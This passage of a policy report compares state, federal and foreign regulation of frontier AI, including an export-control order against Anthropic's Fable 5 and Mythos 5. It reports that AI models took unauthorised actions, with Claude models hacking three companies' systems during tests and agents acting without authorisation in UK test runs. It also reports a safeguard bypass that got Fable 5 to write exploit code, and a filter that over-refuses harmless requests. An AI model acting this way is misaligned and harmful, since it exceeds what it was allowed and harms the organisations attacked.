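| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
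|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In force since January 2026 | January 2027 | Enacted by October 2026 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report on each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
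| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |

None of the three requires state approval before a launch. Developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about those risks, and how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally.

A $3 million fine is 0.6% of the revenue at which the heaviest duties begin, and a much smaller share of the largest companies' revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, because the laws don't clearly limit the total for a single day. Even so, the fines alone would hardly justify the cost of moving a company.

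The duties are also fairly light. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that resembled the industry's existing practice had become law. Legislators may have feared driving companies away or just listened to companies' objections, and the pattern of passed and failed bills fits either explanation.

### Would moving headquarters help?

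These laws would still cover a developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin but kept its customers. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on who trained the model and how much computing power they used. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. These are market-access rules, like the EU's AI Act, but the US Constitution limits a state's power to regulate business elsewhere.

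In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected the pork industry's challenge to a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Farms in other states raised nearly all the pork Californians ate. A state can therefore set conditions for products sold to its residents even if those conditions mostly affect producers elsewhere. No court has yet decided how far this reasoning extends to training an AI model.

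To escape all three laws, a developer would probably have to give up its customers in the three states, which have about 72 million people, roughly a fifth of the US population. In the earlier formula, the developer would lose about a fifth of *V*, the value of the whole market, to avoid publishing some documents and reporting incidents.

Moving might help more with internal deployment. If a developer trained a model in Texas, used it only there and never offered it to Californians, California would have a weaker claim to regulate that use. The developer's other models might still bring the company under California's law, so the courts would have to decide. Whistleblower protections could depend on where employees work, so a move could leave some of them with fewer rights.

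A company can also fall below the revenue threshold without relocating. A laboratory that spends billions on training but has no product to sell might have less than $500 million in revenue. It would still have some duties if its model crossed the computing threshold, but it would not need to publish a safety framework. A spending threshold like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed would cover such a company.

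### The Utah and Texas sandboxes

Utah and Texas invite companies to test AI products under relaxed rules. A 2024 Utah law created an AI office that can sign a "regulatory mitigation" agreement with a company. The agreement can reduce fines, give the company time to correct a violation before the state penalises it, or set special conditions for a test. It lasts up to twelve months, and the office can extend it once for up to twelve more.

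ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health chatbot for teenagers, was the first company to join. Doctronic, another start-up, reached a more ambitious agreement, announced in January 2026. Its AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system handles that class alone.

Texas opened its programme in January 2026 under a 2025 law. A company can test a product for up to 36 months, and the state can't punish it for violating a rule that the programme has waived. The company must report on its test every quarter. The programme can't waive the law's own prohibitions, which include developing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully.

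These waivers help most when a company's product does work that states license, such as medicine. Under its own rules, Utah can let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for patients in Utah, but it can't change who may prescribe drugs to patients in Nevada or waive federal drug law. Utah has about 3.5 million people, so by the earlier formula its approval opens about 1% of the American market.

Doctronic could still benefit by showing Nevada's officials that the system had worked safely in Utah. That would be a good use of a permissive state if Utah published the system's errors as well as its successes. Nevada could still ask for more evidence or refuse permission.

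A frontier developer has less to gain from either programme, because neither can waive California's duty to publish a safety framework and neither state has a comparable frontier law to waive. A developer might join to test a medical or financial product built on its model, but the model would stay subject to the same rules.

### The federal review

President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary early access to frontier models on 2 June 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), he had declined to sign a very similar order less than two weeks earlier. The main difference was that he cut the government's access from 90 days to 30.

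The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA were to decide which models the review covers, using a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Because the test is classified, outsiders cannot check the standard, but the secrecy may also stop attackers from learning what the government looks for.

The review removes most of the reason to compare states on cyber risk, because the federal agencies would examine the same model whether its developer was in California or Texas. But it does not replace the state laws. The order contains nothing about overriding them, although the administration had called for that six months earlier.

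### What Congress has and has not passed

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law that licensed frontier models, gave the government a specific power to block them, or overrode the state frontier laws. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a much broader override, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, from a budget bill.

| Proposal | Main federal rules | Effect on state law | Progress |
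|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (House, June 2026) | Safety frameworks, incident reports and licensed private assessors | Three-year ban on state laws specifically regulating model development | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (House, July 2026) | Similar duties, plus emergency orders to suspend models | No separate state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | In committee, with a revised text promised |
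| Senate draft (September 2026) | Duty to design against catastrophic risks, plus a power to block releases | Would override state AI laws | Talks stalled before the November election |

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the Senate talks. Stan reports that a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court, but that negotiators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people close to the talks saw this as the only bill with a chance before 2027. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that a committee could not take up the bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

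The House bill, the FRONTIER Act, went further as a public text. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to committee on 23 July. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised to share the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, another bipartisan group published an outline of its own bill, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

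*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the July text published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would be provisional and last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

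These orders would also cover modified versions of the model and bind the developer's affiliates, so the developer couldn't avoid an order by moving the model to another company in its group. The procedure would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, which they may have done with Fable 5 in June.

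### Which state laws would the House bills override?

Descriptions of the June draft differed. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and preempt (displace with federal law) certain others, such as a California law on disclosing training data. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft made no distinction between federalizing and preempting.

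The draft's wording suggests that the three frontier laws would lose much of their force. The draft would stop states from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model, and the Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect these three laws most. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal duties, but state legislatures could not add stricter ones on model development for three years.

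The July bill replaced this general ban with a specific one, under which states could not adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. If Congress kept this wording, a court might have to decide whether the ban covers them.

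Two other details of the July text favour developers. The section on state laws has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's ban would have ended after three years. It also protects every company that builds AI models, while most of the federal duties apply only to developers above certain thresholds. A company whose models stayed below 10²⁶ operations could therefore have no duties under the federal law, and states could not require it to report on catastrophic risks. The new federal official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

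Under the bill, states could still enforce general consumer and criminal laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. The bill does not list whistleblower protection among the subjects closed to them. But a state could not require a developer to get its approval before releasing a model if the purpose was to reduce catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore prevent states from requiring frontier licences, and would also prevent a lenient state from offering them.

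### One authority or several

The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security (quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). A federal rule would apply to a developer wherever it put its headquarters. Federal officials can also use classified information about cyberattacks or biological weapons that a state inspector would probably never see.

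The three frontier laws already apply to developers in other states, which weakens the case for preemption as a way to end jurisdiction shopping. Preemption would mainly spare developers from reporting the same incident under several deadlines and writing similar documents more than once. This benefit is modest because the present laws are so alike, but it would grow if more states passed conflicting requirements.

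The main argument against preemption is that it would stop states from making up for a weak federal rule. In a letter to senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups (ARI, 2026) asked Congress to set a minimum standard and let states add to it. Illinois could then keep its audits even if Congress required none. Preemption has caused this problem in banking. In 2004, a few years before the mortgage crisis, the OCC decided that state laws against predatory lending did not bind national banks.

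Trahan's office replies that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure", because state attorneys general could also sue developers. Those lawsuits would help if federal officials failed to enforce a good rule, but not if the rule itself was weak. Under the July bill, a state's lawsuit would have to wait if the US Attorney General sued over the same violation, and only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model. LawAI, a legal research group, called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

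The July bill would also require each of the largest developers to hire a private, federally licensed assessor to report at least every six months on whether the developer was adequately controlling catastrophic risks. The developer could choose among the licensed assessors, much as a manufacturer in the EU chooses a notified body. To discourage leniency, the bill would set rules on conflicts of interest, and an assessor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected.

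But the assessor would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Unlike a fund's depositary, which must replace missing securities, an AI assessor that missed a danger would mainly risk its licence. It might worry more about losing one of its few possible customers.

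## Launching from, or moving to, another country

A developer that moves from California to Texas still has to obey federal law, but one that moves to another country might hope to escape American law. A developer could also keep its headquarters in the United States and move only its computers, launch first in countries with light rules, or publish a model's weights for anyone to download.

| Route | What the developer might escape | What would still apply | Examples by December 2026 |
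|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the company | Orders from its home state | Market-access rules wherever it sells; controls on American chips | No American frontier developer has moved |
| Moving the computers | Rules that depend on where training happens | The home state's power over the company | Data centres abroad, with headquarters unchanged |
| Launching elsewhere first | Waiting for the strictest market | That market's rules once the product arrives there | Several late launches in the EU |
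| Publishing the weights | Later orders to withdraw the model | Local law wherever someone runs a copy | Many, including leading Chinese models |

### Moving the company

American developers may be unable to leave the US. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that to escape the US government's control, a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, including its models' weights. If it kept renting computers from an American cloud provider, for example, officials could still put pressure on it through that provider.

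The president could block the move without asking Congress. Export regulations let the government require a licence to take advanced chips out of the country, even if the company still owns them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) also lets the president freeze assets and stop transactions that involve foreigners, after declaring an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. A departing company would need a foreign bank, landlord or data centre, so it could hardly avoid such transactions. Executives who ignored either law could go to prison.

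The company couldn't leave secretly either, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier developer would need to move millions. The company could abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. The US government could also threaten chip manufacturers that supplied the company, since they depend on American equipment and software. Any bank that wanted to do business in the United States would have to turn the company away.

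Redwood Research concludes that developers can't credibly threaten to leave in order to prevent regulation. In the earlier formula, the cost of moving (*M*) would be so high that no foreign regulator could be lenient enough to make up for it.

A developer could challenge part of this plan in court. IEEPA does not let the president restrict the exchange of informational materials, and federal judges relied on that exception when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. The developer could argue that model weights are informational materials too. But the controls on chips do not depend on IEEPA, and even a successful lawsuit could take months, during which competitors would keep training.

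The argument is less certain for a company that expands abroad gradually. A developer could open research offices in London and Tokyo, rent data centres in several countries and do most of its new hiring abroad. Each step would look like ordinary growth, and the US government has supported some expansion of this kind, including OpenAI's plan for a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi. Redwood Research expects officials to resist a gradual departure too, and cites a Biden-era rule, since rescinded, that required companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. Even if officials did not resist, the developer would remain an American company until it moved its headquarters and cut its last important ties, which officials would notice.

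Researchers could also resign and found a new company in another country, which export controls on chips would not prevent. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. However, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses outside estimates of computing power to place Mistral and Canada's Cohere below the threshold in California's frontier law. A new company would also need chips that American firms design, so the US government could still use export controls to limit its growth.

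Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds agents on other companies' models, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. The move made it easier to attract American investors, so lenient AI rules may have had little to do with the choice. When Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export controls. A company's home country may therefore still claim power over it after it leaves.

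### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A developer that stays in the United States remains exposed to orders like the one that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyberdefence. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

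The government then learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass, which had led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

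Formally, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement. Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreigner access to either model, even an employee in San Francisco, because American law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- **Emerging technology.** Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
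- **Military intelligence.** Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

The department often sends such letters privately to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

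After Anthropic turned off both models for everyone, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers to look for hidden uses of the models, such as software that automatically switched to Anthropic's latest release.

### Objections and withdrawal

The main legal objection was that using a model over the internet is not an export. The customer sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commerce Department had taken a similar view of cloud software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests legislators doubted the department already had that power.

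In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and the public as the 2018 law required, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked whether models that anyone could download had the same capability.

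Anthropic tested this last point and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, shutting down Fable 5 did not take this capability away from anyone. The same bypass might have worked for more dangerous tasks, but Anthropic found that it gave no access to the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government published no evidence against it.

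An administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the concerns had led to the order (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Other people suspected retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. Dean Ball, a policy expert quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

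On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, perhaps because officials could choose its users one by one. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

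Four days later he withdrew the June 12 controls on both models. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejected harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

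No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The department could therefore issue a similar order again, and a developer cannot rule out losing its foreign customers within hours. This gives American developers a new reason to leave, although the same export powers would make leaving harder.

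### Moving the computers

A developer can keep its headquarters in one country and train its models in another, which can matter under laws that depend on where an act takes place. Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, for copying its photographs to train an image generator, but dropped that part of the case in 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Stability AI may have used computers abroad only because they were available, but their location still weakened Getty's claim.

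Developers cannot avoid a market-access rule by training their models in another country. The AI Act, for example, requires them to adopt a copyright policy for any general-purpose model they offer in the EU, wherever they trained it.

In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) predicted that AI companies would spread their operations across borders as tax evaders do. A holding company in Bermuda might run an Irish firm's algorithm in a Brazilian data centre and send the profits to Guernsey. He compared this to shipowners registering their vessels in Panama or Liberia to avoid strict safety rules. Three years later, no frontier developer is known to work this way. A shipowner can change a ship's flag with paperwork, but a frontier developer needs enormous data centres and a steady supply of new chips, and the US government can interfere with both.

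American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, so some rented time on such chips in other Asian countries. In November 2026 the US government issued a rule against this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre now needs a licence to use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The restriction depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is based, so renting a computer in Malaysia no longer avoids it.

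The rule also makes it harder for other developers to move. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying users with headquarters in the United States. A developer with its headquarters in the United States can therefore expand in Singapore more easily than one that has moved its headquarters there. Officials wrote the rule with Chinese companies in mind, but it supports Redwood Research's argument that a developer that left would lose its chips.

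### Countries with light rules

Most countries do not require developers to test their models, so a developer has little need to search for a lenient one. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. They looked for provisions on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous AI and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

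Many governments have created institutes that can study models but can't act on what they find. Prohibitions are almost four times as likely to target a use of AI as a capability. For example, a law might forbid people to use a model for fraud without requiring the developer to check how well the model can deceive. Such a law usually applies only after someone has misused the model.

The 22% figure counts a minor reporting duty and a major testing duty as one provision each, so it is a rough measure of strictness. The differences may also grow. Schwab and colleagues note that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for providers, although neither country has a large enough market to influence frontier developers as the EU can.

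### Products that reached Europe late

For most developers, the practical choice is whether to launch in the EU at the same time as elsewhere. American companies have delayed or withheld several AI products there:

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023, US and UK | July 2023 | Talks with privacy regulators |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023, US | March 2025 | Poor quality without training on Europeans' posts |
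| Meta's first Llama models that could analyse images | September 2024 | Licence excluded developers based in the EU | Unpredictable regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Risks to privacy and security from EU competition law |

Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, as it did later for Siri AI, while Google and Meta were mainly dealing with data-protection law. None of the companies blamed the AI Act alone.

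Bard is the most useful case for judging regulators. Britain had kept almost the same data-protection law after leaving the EU, yet British users got the chatbot nearly four months before EU users. The gap may therefore have come from how Google expected the authorities to apply the law, or from commercial reasons. The Irish regulator, the DPC, asked for more information before the European launch, and Google added privacy controls and explanations for users, so Europeans got a somewhat better product.

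Regulation probably contributed to the delay of Meta's assistant in Europe, but Meta's explanation is harder to accept in full. Meta said in June 2024 that it couldn't launch the assistant there because the DPC had asked it to postpone training on Europeans' posts, which it described as essential data. It launched the assistant there in March 2025, two months before that training began.

These companies launched first in the United States, where they had their headquarters and many of their customers. That is weak evidence of jurisdiction shopping, because they would probably have started there anyway. A first launch in a small country with no particular connection to the developer's business would be stronger evidence.

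An early launch elsewhere can help EU authorities by showing them what goes wrong. For example, the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5 led to a government order within three days of the model's release. But a later EU launch protects only the people who would have used the product. If a model is good at hacking, a criminal in a country where it is available can use it to attack a hospital in Germany.

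### Britain's fear of losing access

Some governments worry that strict rules would keep the best models out of their countries. On 6 December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law on frontier AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reynolds opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release and thought no country could pass such a law alone. Officials also feared that the UK's AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

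The institute depends on companies' goodwill, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have voluntary agreements to let it examine their models before release, as Sandle reports for Reuters. If a company could no longer give access informally, it might share less, and the institute would have fewer chances to find problems before the public did.

Companies would be less likely to abandon the British market. The EU has much stricter rules, yet GovAI found that most models still launched there on time. But the EU is a larger market, so developers have more reason to put up with its rules than they would with Britain's. Still, a company that already lets the institute test its models would have little extra work if the test became compulsory, unless the law also made it wait for approval.

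The US government is a bigger threat to British access, and Britain's light rules have not removed that threat. British customers lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else. The chair of a UK Parliament committee said at a hearing that the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models in recent weeks. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited a report in The Telegraph that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing American models. Britain had no law on frontier AI when these events happened, though the US government might react even more harshly if it passed one.

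Liam Byrne, a Labour member of Parliament, replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer had made this case in more detail in *Global AI Governance* (2024), arguing that a country without its own frontier developers can regulate the local businesses that use foreign models. A British bank has offices, staff and money in Britain, so the authorities can inspect or fine it without help from abroad. Its law-abiding competitors also have a reason to report violations, because they don't want to lose business to a bank that saves money by breaking the rules.

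This would work well for the bank-account agent. The British financial regulator could bar banks from offering it until its error rate fell, and the American developer would have to improve it or lose those customers. But Hacker and colleagues accept that local businesses cannot control every risk from the underlying model. If the model could help strangers break into the bank's systems, rules for the bank's own use of AI would not be enough. For such risks, they recommend that countries cooperate on international technical standards, since few states acting alone can enforce their rules against a large foreign developer.

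### Using a model without selling it

A developer can avoid the rules of most host states by using a model only internally. Internal deployment requires no launch and creates no local customers, but it can still be valuable. A developer that found a country's testing rules too strict could therefore sell a weaker model there and use its best one internally for longer.

The AI Act covers some internal use. Kwon and Casper explain that a company can put a system "into service" by supplying it for its own use. If the company builds a general-purpose model into that system, the Act's preamble suggests that the model counts as being on the market. But this applies to use in the EU, so a developer that gives the system to employees in San Francisco but not Dublin can argue that it has put nothing into service in the EU.

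The Act also covers AI systems abroad whose output people use in the EU. A developer that used an internal system to write reports for clients in Paris would probably come under this rule. It is much less clear whether the rule would apply if the system only helped train a new model that the developer later sold in Europe. The EU could regulate the new model without knowing much about the system that helped create it.

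Host states also have little information about how developers use models internally. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a developer has to produce its detailed safety report when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper find that when a model stays inside the company, officials mainly receive reports of serious incidents and a general description of the company's safety procedures.

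California and New York require the largest developers to send them confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries do not include the underlying test results, and neither state can check them independently. California's law allows officials to share the summaries with other state agencies and the federal government, but does not list foreign governments. A company can also change a model a great deal within three months by continuing to train it on the company's own code and connecting it to more tools.

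Internal use can still harm people in other countries. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Sandle. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in ten of its own test runs. A country whose companies suffered such an attack could apply its ordinary hacking laws, but only after the damage was done. Its rules for selling AI would not have required anyone to get permission for the test.

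There is good evidence that the rules for internal use have gaps, but not that developers keep models internal to exploit those gaps. Developers have ordinary reasons for keeping models internal, such as finishing safety tests or saving scarce computing power for research.

### Weights that anyone can download

A country finds it hardest to enforce a refusal when a model's weights have been published. Meta excluded developers based in the EU from its Llama licence, so it could threaten to sue a company in Berlin that used the model openly. But the company could get the weights from someone who had downloaded them elsewhere, and Meta might not find out. A government that refused permission for the model would have the same problem.

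Italy's action against DeepSeek shows that blocking an app does not remove the model. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection regulator ordered the Chinese developer to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. The weights of DeepSeek's models stayed online, so an Italian company could still download them and run them on its own computers. Doing so also kept its customers' data away from DeepSeek, which addressed one of the regulator's main concerns. If the regulator had instead worried that the model could help hackers, the order would have been almost useless, because hackers could download the weights too.

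Large models are still difficult to run. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, so it needs far more memory than a home computer has. Most people who use it rent a server or go through a company that has one. A country can regulate the companies within its borders that provide these servers, but a criminal group can rent one in another country.

Chinese developers publish some of the most capable models of this kind, which limits what an American or European permission requirement can achieve. When the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from offering Fable 5, anyone could still use Kimi K2.7, which had reproduced the exploit that worried officials. The order kept Fable 5's other abilities from potential attackers while it lasted. But it could not keep them from producing the exploit in Amazon's report, because Moonshot had already released Kimi K2.7 from China and the Chinese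 government had not stopped it.

A government that withholds permission from a closed model prevents misuse only of abilities that no downloadable model has. That protection lasts until a developer in any country publishes weights with the same abilities, but even a few months of it can be worthwhile. Software companies could use the time to fix vulnerabilities that the closed model finds, if the government lets them use the model.

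## What host states can do to stop a product cleared elsewhere

A government can act against a company that sells a product in its territory, even if it can't keep a model's weights off its citizens' computers. Inside the EU this is harder when another state's authority has licensed the company, because the licence would be little use as a passport to other member states if each of them could ignore it. EU law therefore gives host states emergency powers, usually called precautionary measures, but attaches conditions to them.

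### Six powers compared

| Power | What triggers it | Who must hear first | How soon the host may act | How long the measure lasts | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiFID II, Article 86 (investment firms) | Clear evidence of a breach, then continuing harm to local investors or markets | Home authority | Once the home authority's measures have failed | No fixed limit | Courts; ESMA, in a dispute referred to it |
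| MiCA, Article 102 (crypto firms) | Clear grounds to suspect irregularities, which then continue and break the law | Home authority and ESMA | Once the home authority's measures have failed | No fixed limit | Courts; ESMA, if the home authority objects |
| UCITS directive, Article 108 (funds) | Clear evidence of a breach, then continuing harm to local investors | Home authority | Once the home authority's measures have failed, or it has not acted in a reasonable time | No fixed limit | Courts; ESMA, in a dispute referred to it |
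| GDPR, Article 66 (personal data) | Urgent need to protect people's rights, in exceptional circumstances | Nobody; other regulators hear afterwards | Immediately | Three months at most | Courts; the Board decides on anything longer |
| AI Act, Articles 79 and 81 | A risky system breaks the Act and the company does not correct it | The company | After a deadline of up to 15 working days | Until the Commission rejects it | Commission, within six months |
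| AI Act, Article 82 | A high-risk system obeys the Act but is still dangerous | The national body responsible for the rights at stake | When its evaluation is complete | No fixed limit | Commission, with no deadline |

Under the three financial laws, the home authority acts first. If a Cypriot broker misleads French savers, the French regulator has to collect clear evidence, send it to CySEC and see whether CySEC's response works. If it doesn't, the French regulator can close the French market to the broker after informing CySEC again. None of the three laws sets the home authority a deadline in days, so a lenient authority can largely decide how long the host has to wait. The host also can't act just because the home authority is lenient. It needs evidence against the firm, and a hasty licence doesn't show that the firm has done anything wrong.

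The GDPR lets a regulator act first and explain afterwards, but its measures can last only three months. The AI Act has no home-state licence that host states must respect, so a national authority only has to give the company time to correct the problem before acting.

The bank-account agent would probably fall under payment law instead. Article 30 of the EU's second payment services directive lets a host authority take temporary measures, without waiting for the home authority, in an emergency that seriously threatens local users as a group. An agent that was emptying accounts in one country would likely qualify.

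### An AI Act ban, step by step

Suppose the small Lisbon firm launches its recruitment agent, which Polish officials had refused to let it test, across the EU in early 2028, and Polish applicants complain. The steps below show how the AI Act procedure would work in this case. They follow the European Commission's *Article 79* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 81*, but the dates are invented.

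1. The Polish authority has sufficient reason to think that the agent endangers people's fundamental rights, so it evaluates whether the agent meets the Act's requirements. It works with the national bodies that protect those rights. The evaluation has no deadline.
2. On Monday 6 March the authority finds that the firm trained the agent on unsuitable data, and orders it to correct the agent or withdraw it. The firm gets 15 working days at most, which takes it to 27 March. It has to correct the agent in every member state, not just in Poland.
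3. The firm does nothing, so on 27 March the authority bans the agent in Poland and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody has objected by 27 June, the ban counts as justified and the other authorities must restrict the agent in their own markets.
5. If the Portuguese authority objects, the Commission consults both sides and decides by 27 September, six months after the notification. If it supports Poland, every member state must act. If it doesn't, Poland must lift the ban.

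Poland can therefore protect its own residents three weeks after its order, but applicants elsewhere might wait almost seven months. The deadlines are shorter if the agent does something the Act prohibits outright, such as manipulating people in harmful ways. Objections would then be due by 26 April, and the Commission would have to decide by 26 May.

A serious incident can also speed up an authority's response. Under the rules reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, an authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a company's report. But the company usually has up to 15 days to send the report, so three weeks could pass between its discovery of the incident and the authority's response.

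An authority also needs a rule that the company has broken. Its notice to other states must identify the kind of breach, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* lists four: a prohibited practice, a failure to meet the high-risk requirements, a defect in the official technical standards, or a lack of transparency, such as not telling people they are talking to a machine. If a firm launches a recruitment agent before the high-risk requirements begin in December 2027 and leaves it unchanged, a host authority may have very little to enforce.

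### Systems that comply but are still dangerous

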